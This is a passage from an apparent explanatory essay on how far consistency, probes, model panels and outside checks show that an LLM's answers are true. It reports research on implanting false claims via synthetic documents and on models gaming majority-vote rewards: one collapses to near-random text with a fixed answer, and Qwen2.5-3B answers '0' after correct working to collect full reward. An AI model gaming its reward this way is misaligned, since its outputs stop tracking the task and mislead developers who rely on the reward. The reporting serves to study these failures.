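A model's internal activity might distinguish a false answer from a true one even when its behavior does not. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on this activity, using 200 general-knowledge questions with known answers, and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for many claims that the model had seen only in its prompt and would abandon under pressure, so the probe's output is a poor guide to how firmly a model holds a claim.

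A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and also tested it on 20 facts they had not trained into it. They looked for a single pattern of activity that separated true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested that pattern on the remaining one. This probe detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. The table compares these results with those from the challenges to the larger model.

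| Kind of false claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Did it escape the strict probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | Yes, in every case |
| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | In three of five cases |
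| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | No |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity falls off with the cube of distance | Often not | No |

A successful probe does not show that the model "secretly" rejects a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

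#### Four conditions for a belief

A claim that a model repeats, applies and defends starts to look like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for calling an internal state one. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
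- **Coherence:** the states for related sentences fit together, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to work out what to write.

A stable answer is evidence of coherence, which is only one of the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak on its own because properties other than truth can have it. For example, a model might keep track of what is true in a novel where New York lies farther north than Rome. It could deny that Rome is farther north, give New York the higher latitude and handle "and" and "not" correctly without contradicting itself. A probe that found this state would pass any test of coherence, even though it tracked what is true in the novel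 rather than in the world.

A probe can also be accurate on one set of sentences without tracking truth. Some earlier probes were right about more than 80 percent of simple facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

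A false claim can still satisfy all four conditions, because accuracy applies to the model's knowledge as a whole, not to each item in it. The model could hold the 450°F claim alongside thousands of correct ones and use it in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this when they compare someone who controls a model's training to Descartes's demon, who could feed a person only falsehoods. Their conditions help a user decide whether a model believes a claim, but the user still has to check whether the claim is true.

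#### Signals that fade with the wording

Probes also work less well after the changes of wording that a stable answer survives. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models, using statements altered in ways meant to preserve the facts. They added typing errors, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, as in "Farther north than New York, Rome is."

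Probes of Llama 3.1 8B ranked true statements above false ones at least 96 percent of the time when the statements were simple and in their original form. The probes did worse on altered text to which the model assigned lower probability. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set, so the decline was not just old probes failing on unfamiliar sentences. It was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly on a standard test.

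These results make it risky to check a stable answer by looking for an equally stable signal inside the model, because the signal may fade while the answer stays the same. However, one of the rewordings Haller and colleagues tested imitated Yoda's speech, and most people don't write that way. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to generate unusual ones automatically without changing their meaning. Typing errors can also make a name unrecognisable, which makes the fact itself harder to identify.

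Negation did not weaken their main probe's signal, which suggests that the failures Herrmann and Levinstein found came from the earlier probes' training. The effect of model size is also unclear. Probes of internal activity deteriorated fastest on the largest Llama model, while answers to direct questions about whether a statement was true became slightly more robust as the models grew.

### When agreement earns the reward

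The documents about cakes taught one particular claim. Developers can also train for stability itself, by rewarding a model when its answers agree. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The attraction is that nobody has to supply the correct answers. Each round of training had four steps:

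1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program extracted the final answers and found the most common one for each problem.
3. Every solution with that answer received a reward of 1, and every other solution received 0.
4. The program adjusted the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that 14 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 12, ten end in 15 and the other eight are scattered. The average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44. The basic version of the method adjusts the model according to how far each solution's reward is from this average, which is +0.56 for solutions ending in 12 and −0.44 for all the others. If the correct answer is 15, training on this problem pushes the model away from it while raising the consistency score.

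Training with majority voting worked surprisingly well at first. At its best, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems kept out of training. With two of the three training sets, the gains matched those from training with an answer key. With the third, a set of about 17,400 harder problems called DAPO, the model reached 75 percent of the final performance it achieved with the answer key.

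But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the reward jumped because the model's answers agreed with each other more than ever. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earned a high reward because the reward measured agreement between answers and never checked them against the problem.

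Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, pointed out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model's working reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its working reached the correct formula. In both cases the model then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward.

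Rewording the sucrose question would probably have produced another 0. Asking about both sucrose and the wheel would have exposed the fault immediately, just as swapping the cities exposes a model that always says "yes".

How long the method helps depends on the model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only the Qwen versions specialised in mathematics improved steadily. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Majority voting did help the base version of that model after the researchers trained it on written-out reasoning, and it helped more if they had first trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Agreement therefore seems to be a better guide when the model can already reason about the subject.

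Zhang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. After each step of a solution, they measured how likely the model was to give that solution's final answer compared with the answers from other attempts. The reward was higher if the steps favored the solution's own answer early and kept doing so, and it included a bonus for exploring less probable steps. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems when trained with this reward, compared with 51.8 percent when trained with an answer key. The reward rules out some agreement that the reasoning doesn't support, but a solution that makes a mistake in its first line and reasons consistently from it could also score well.

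#### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers often doesn't entrench its mistakes, even though the vote only returns the answer the model already favours. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. The weights change once for a whole batch of problems, 256 in the paper's main runs. With batches of a practical size, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from the other problems in the batch, and less than 1 percent comes from the problem itself.

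A wrong majority on one problem matters mainly if wrong majorities on other problems push the weights the same way. Someone who takes 77 steps north ends up 77 steps away, but someone who takes each step in a random direction typically ends up only about nine steps away, the square root of 77. Correct answers tend to push in a shared direction because similar reasoning solves many problems. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong majorities pointed in almost unrelated directions.

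The cosine between two updates is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On five models, the expected update from majority voting and the expected update from an answer key had a cosine of 1, within measurement error. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first training batch, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

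The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Reversing 20 percent of the correct rewards at random did not change the expected direction, but reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so the training would have led slightly away from the correct answers.

Training a model on some problems can even correct its majority answer on others. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which the researchers chose for training. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This supports rewarding agreement, since it shows that the method can do more than reinforce the answers the model already gave most often.

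The gain still came mostly from the model giving its most common answer more often. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by about 24 percentage points, but the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by less than 3, from 74.7 to 77.2 percent. With an answer key, the accuracy of the most common answer reached 84.5 percent. The training runs were short and used only one model, and over the nine steps that the researchers checked, errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would.

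Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when many problems share an error, such as a widespread misconception, or when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. Shared misconceptions are the errors that rewording is least likely to reveal, so training on majority votes could strengthen them without any sign of it in a consistency score.

### When a wrong majority locks in

In test-time training, a developer trains a model, usually repeatedly, on the same questions it has to answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model this way on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, using majority voting, its accuracy stayed high, but it came to give the same answer every time it attempted a given problem, for nearly all the problems. Some of those answers can be wrong, and after such training, agreement between a model's attempts no longer helps to identify them.

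In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how a model settles on an answer to each question during training. They count a question as locked in when one answer reaches 95 percent probability. If two answers start out close, luck in the first few rounds of sampling can put either ahead. The leader then wins more votes, which earn it more rewards and make it still more likely. In the question sets on which training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none later switched to a different answer.

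In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not directly change the scores of the others, the chance that the second-placed answer wins is

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g)

Here Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and g is the leader's initial advantage divided by the typical size of the accumulated noise. If g is zero, the two answers are equally likely to win. The runner-up wins about 31 percent of the time at g = 0.5 and about 2 percent at g = 2. Smaller training steps reduce the noise, which makes the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

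In a real network the answers share weights, so training that makes a third answer less likely can also make one of the two leading answers less likely. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in their predictions. On multiple-choice questions, they predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The theory covers answers that are a single token, such as the letter of an option, so it may not apply to long answers.

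Suppose a model starts out almost equally likely to give the correct answer or a common mistake. Two training runs that differ only in their random samples could then produce models that give different answers. Each model would be almost perfectly consistent, and a user who talked to only one of them could not tell from its consistency that training could easily have produced the other answer.

Developers can try to prevent lock-in by giving rare answers a bonus reward. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate that, in a simplified model with one leading answer and groups of G samples, this bonus has to exceed 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.37 for 16 samples. This threshold applies if developers add the bonus before the standard step that rescales the rewards within each group. If they add it afterwards, the bonus has to be two to three times as large.

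In a test on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, although any single answer was less likely to be correct. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. Such exploration may save a correct minority answer for someone who has another way to recognise it, but it can't make that answer the majority.

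### Training a model to resist opinions

Developers can use rewards for consistency more narrowly, to reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user without reason. They ask the model a question neutrally and record its answer. They then add an opinion that should not affect the answer, such as "I think it's New York", and train the model to give the recorded answer to the longer prompt. This method needs no answer key, and it trains the model to ignore the part of the prompt that used to sway it.

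Keeping the recorded answers fixed should also make collapse less likely. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them, training became much more stable, and the results were about as good as before. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, however, fixed answers were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the improvement that an answer key would bring.

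An example with invented numbers shows what the training can improve. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly when nobody offers an opinion. When a user suggests a wrong answer, the model changes 140 of its correct answers to wrong ones and 180 of its 300 wrong answers to the user's. The developer then trains the model until users' opinions have no effect on its answers.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Before training | After training |
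|---|---|---|
| Right when the user offers no opinion | 700 | 700 |
| Right when the user suggests a wrong answer | 560 | 700 |
| Same answer with and without the opinion | 680 | 1,000 |
| Share of these matching answers that are right | 82% | 70% |

The trained model is better, because it gives 140 more correct answers to users with mistaken opinions. But a matching answer is now weaker evidence. Before training, it raised a user's confidence from 70 to 82 percent, because the model was more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. After training, 300 wrong answers survive the test, up from 120, and a matching answer leaves confidence at 70 percent.

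Training for consistency across paraphrases has the same effect in the earlier model of settled answers. In the first example, an answer that stayed the same across five framings had an 89 percent probability of being true. If training makes the language model keep whichever answer it happened to give first on the unsettled questions, every answer becomes settled and 78 percent are right. An answer that stays the same across five framings is then no more likely to be true than a single answer. The user no longer sees the conflicting replies that revealed unsettled answers on 28 percent of the questions, but the language model still makes mistakes on those questions.

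The training can also teach the model to ignore evidence if some of the added opinions come from people who know the subject or include a sound argument. Ma and colleagues observed this side effect. The developer can reduce the risk by mixing in prompts where the new information should change the answer, such as the example of the medical test in two clinics.

A consistency score is most informative about a trained model when it comes from kinds of framing not used in training. A model trained to ignore "I think it's New York" might still change its answer when the same suggestion appears in a pasted email, and that change would be a useful warning. If the training carries over to the email, that warning disappears too. Users seldom know which framings a developer trained on, so anyone who relies on a measured accuracy rate for stable answers should measure it again for each new version of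 the model.

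## Agreement between different models, and checks of another kind

A user who has run out of useful rewordings can put the question to a different model. The second model has its own weights, so it might not repeat a mistake that the first one learned in training. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so both models can learn the same falsehood. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they give the same wrong answers.

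Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

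Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed.

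The 33 percent baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, two of them choosing independently will match 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer is. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was modest, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

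The correction helps researchers who want to know whether two models resemble each other. A user needs the uncorrected figure, because models that are all prone to the same wrong answer will repeat it whether or not they are otherwise alike.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found errors in at least 3.3 percent of the labels on average. Suppose a key is wrong for 3 percent of questions and every model answers those questions correctly. If two strong models are each marked wrong on 8 percent of all questions, they will agree on three-eighths of those for this reason alone. For two weak models each marked wrong on 30 percent, the share is only a tenth.

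### A panel of nine judges

Developers often use a panel of models to grade other models' work, hoping that judges from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

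The individual judges were right between 64 and 72 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones by the formula for effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority verdict was right for 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge for 71.8 percent. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty but independent errors, their majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

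All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9 percent of these unanimous verdicts were right. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99 percent, with practically no wrong verdicts instead of 29. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Kohli then tried rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature. The number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

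The human majority is a debatable standard of truth. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and for some of these the "correct" label may only be the most popular of several defensible ones. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were labelling a pair a contradiction when the annotators did not. The models may all be using a broader definition of contradiction rather than misunderstanding the sentences.

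Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many effective votes as the models. This comparison favours people because it defines the correct answer as the one most humans chose.

The judges were still not independent when tested against a firmer standard. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two replies, and a fixed answer key gives the correct choice. The panel of nine was right 92.7 percent of the time but counted as only 1.99 independent votes. The best single judge was right 95.5 percent of the time.

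The result was similar in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and a user could not have known which model to believe.

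### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been decided. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. At that average, the formula for effective votes makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

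These correlations exaggerate how far the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and each give probabilities that vary independently around 50 percent, by about 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

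The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The human forecasters on Metaculus also had a much better Brier score than the best model (0.084 against 0.161), so the events were more predictable than the models' forecasts suggest.

### Why the estimates of shared error differ

These results seem to conflict with the 9.6 percent overlap that Tan and colleagues found between the self-consistent errors of two models. Much of the difference arises because the researchers counted different things. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions, each of which a first model answers wrongly in the same way every time.

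| What happens when a second model gets the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| It is also wrong | 400 |
| It gives the same wrong answer | 160 |
| It gives the same wrong answer in every sample | 96 |

For the same two models, Kim and colleagues would divide 160 by 400 and report that the models agree on 40 percent of the questions they both miss, while Tan and colleagues would divide 96 by 1,000 and report 9.6 percent.

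The answer format also affects how often models' errors match. Tan and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, so there were many ways to be wrong. With only three wrong options, even unrelated errors will match a third of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a four-option science question, they chose the same wrong option 50 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the Claude model. Their general preferences for certain letters would have produced 27 to 38 percent. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions. On competition problems with whole-number answers, confident errors were often spread across different numbers.

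The figures also differ because the 9.6 percent comparison used a much larger second model, while the leaderboard averages include many pairs of closely related models.

### When a second model is worth asking

A reply from a second model usually adds more than another reply from the first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The correlation between the errors of two replies was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for effective votes, a second reply adds about 0.05 of a vote if it comes from the same model and 0.26 if it comes from a different one. Thirty replies from one model count as 1.1 votes, and thirty from different models count as 1.65. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other pairs.

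Under Goldman's test, how much the user's confidence should change depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's right answers and how often it repeats the wrong ones. In the example above, the second model repeats 160 of the first one's 1,000 errors, or 16 percent. If the questions had been multiple choice and the models had given the same answer to 60 percent of the questions they both missed, the second model would have repeated 24 percent of the first one's errors.

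Suppose a user has reworded a question until confidence reached the 90 percent ceiling in the model of settled answers, and the second language model repeats 90 percent of the first one's right answers.

| Kind of question | Wrong answers the second model repeats | Confidence if the models agree | Confidence if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 16% | 98% | 52% |
| Multiple choice | 24% | 97% | 54% |
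| Popular misconception | 70% | 92% | 75% |

For an ordinary question, one agreeing reply from a second model can raise confidence above the ceiling that no number of rewordings could pass. A disagreeing reply lowers confidence to little more than 50 percent, so it can also reveal a learned falsehood. A second model's reply is much less informative when the question involves a popular misconception, and the 90 percent starting point was probably too high for such a question.

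The second model's accuracy matters most when it disagrees. If it repeated half of the first model's right answers, a disagreement about an open question would lower confidence in the first model's answer only from 90 to 84 percent, because a weak model will often disagree with a correct answer. Agreement would still raise confidence to 97 percent, since a weak model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

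*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows why accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a group of models. In one example, groups of four models judged the true claim that material travels along nerve fibres in both directions. A mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 percent got it right. A group averaging 81 percent got it wrong because it consisted mostly of GPT models that shared the error.

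They also calculate how far adding models can reduce the error rate on true-or-false questions. In their model, each language model has a hidden score on every question, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. It answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. As the group grows, the separate parts average out, but the shared part remains. The error rate can then never fall below

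Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two models, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, even infinitely many models will be wrong on about 12 percent of questions. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is about 3 percent.

It is hard to tell from the outside which models make different errors. Tieman and Markou compressed two models' replies to open-ended prompts, separately and together, as a zip program would. If the replies share many patterns, the joint file is much smaller than the two separate files combined. After a correction for how often each character appears, their index of shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the replies did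 not separate the pairs that way. The association was modest, and they did not test whether choosing models by this method makes a group more accurate.

The second model should answer the original question without seeing the first one's answer. A model that sees an answer may adopt it, like a follower of Goldman's guru, and its agreement would then not be independent evidence. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can also avoid this problem with the method described in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026). The second model writes no answer, and software measures how low a probability it assigns to the words of the first model's answer. The paper presents this as a complement to repeated sampling.

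### What climate scientists learned about agreement

Climate scientists have struggled with the same problem since the 1990s. The projections in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came from about two dozen computer models of the atmosphere and oceans. Many had similar designs, some shared large parts of their code, and some research centres contributed more than one version of the same model.

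Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 of these models with observations of the late twentieth century, using 35 quantities such as rainfall and surface temperature. They removed the pattern of error that the models had in common, then measured how similar the remaining errors were. The 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by one method and about 9 by another. When they left the common error in, one of the methods gave three to four.

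Someone studying how the models differ may reasonably remove the error they share, but someone who wants to know whether a result is true should keep it, because a shared error could make all the models agree on something false. Researchers face the same choice when they correct language models' agreement for tempting wrong answers.

Combining climate models is still useful. According to RealClimate (2018), a website run by climate scientists, the average of all the models generally matches observations better than any individual model does. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but leaves shared ones. The panels of language models did not gain in this way, partly because a vote can only choose among the answers given. If one model puts a city two degrees too far north and another puts it two degrees too far south, the average of their answers is right, but a vote between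 them can only select a wrong answer.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considers three things that agreement between climate models might provide: a reason to think a prediction is probably true, a reason to be significantly more confident in it, and a more secure claim to have evidence for it. Parker concludes that the arguments examined establish none of these for the climate models of the time. This is no reason to doubt that the planet is warming, because temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases also support that conclusion, but Parker argues that agreement between the models adds little to such evidence.

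The philosopher Corey Dethier largely accepts this but thinks the problem is relying on agreement, and that scientists can learn more from the models in other ways. Agreement is especially unreliable when the hypotheses overlap, because whether two models agree then depends on which threshold is chosen. If one model predicts 2.6 degrees of warming and another predicts 3.4, they agree that warming will exceed two degrees but disagree about whether it will exceed three.

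A similar problem arises if one language model puts Rome at 41.9 degrees north and another puts it at 52. Both latitudes are north of New York's, so a user who asks only which city is farther north will get the same answer from both models and won't find out that one of them is badly wrong about Rome. Asking for the latitudes makes a disagreement more likely to show.

Users of language models can test now how often two models make the same error, using questions with known answers, whereas climate scientists must wait decades to check a forecast for the year 2100.

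### Checks that share fewer errors

Asking another model is only one of several ways to check an answer from outside. The table lists six checks, starting with the one that has the most in common with the model's original answer.

| Check | What it may share with the original answer |
|---|---|
| The same question in another language | The weights, and most of what the model learned |
| Another model | Much of the training text |
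| Documents found by a search | The source of the original mistake |
| A calculation | The starting numbers and the formula |
| A computer-checked proof | The assumptions and the reading of the question |
| A new observation | The reading of the question |

This order is a rule of thumb. A good atlas is a better check on Rome's latitude than a calculation that starts from a wrong number, and many questions have no answer that anyone could calculate or prove.

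Translating a question can expose a mistake that the model learned mainly from text in one language. Someone unsure about the capital of Burundi might also ask in French, an official language there, because French text may mention the move to Gitega more often. But if most of the text in both languages names the old capital, both answers will be out of date.

A search can find text that is newer than the model or that its training left out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers must come from better models or from basing answers on documents (grounding), not from consensus. The documents need checking too. If the model learned a misprinted date of birth from the web, the search may only find the same pages again. Searching for the person's name alone is safer than adding the date the model gave, which favours pages that repeat that date. If the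 error began in a parish register, checking the register won't reveal it either.

A calculation avoids arithmetic slips and any tendency to favour the city named first. A short program can convert Rome's 41°54′ to 41.90 degrees and New York's 40°43′ to 40.72, then compare them. But if the model supplied the latitudes and swapped them, the program will confirm the wrong answer, so the latitudes need to come from another source. The formula can also be wrong. In the example of the two clinics, a program that uses a prevalence of 1 percent for both will give a 9 percent chance of disease each time, even though its arithmetic is correct.

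A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the stated assumptions. Once it accepts a proof, the reliability of the model that wrote the proof no longer matters. But the theorem may differ from what the user meant. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is provable, because there are no such numbers. Lean also defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0, which can make a formula mean something its author didn't intend. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Facts about the world also need a separate check, since Lean can prove that 41.9 is greater than 40.7 but not that these are the latitudes of Rome and New York.

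A new observation can check an answer without relying on the model or on anything people have written about the subject. At noon on an equinox, the sun's height above the horizon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, which is about 48.1 degrees in Rome and 49.3 in New York. Two people with good instruments could measure these angles to settle which city is farther north. The difference is only 1.2 degrees, so an instrument that can be off by two degrees would not be accurate enough. The observers must also be in the right places. In Rome, Georgia, the sun would stand at about 56 degrees, so even a perfectly accurate measurement there would wrongly put New York farther north.
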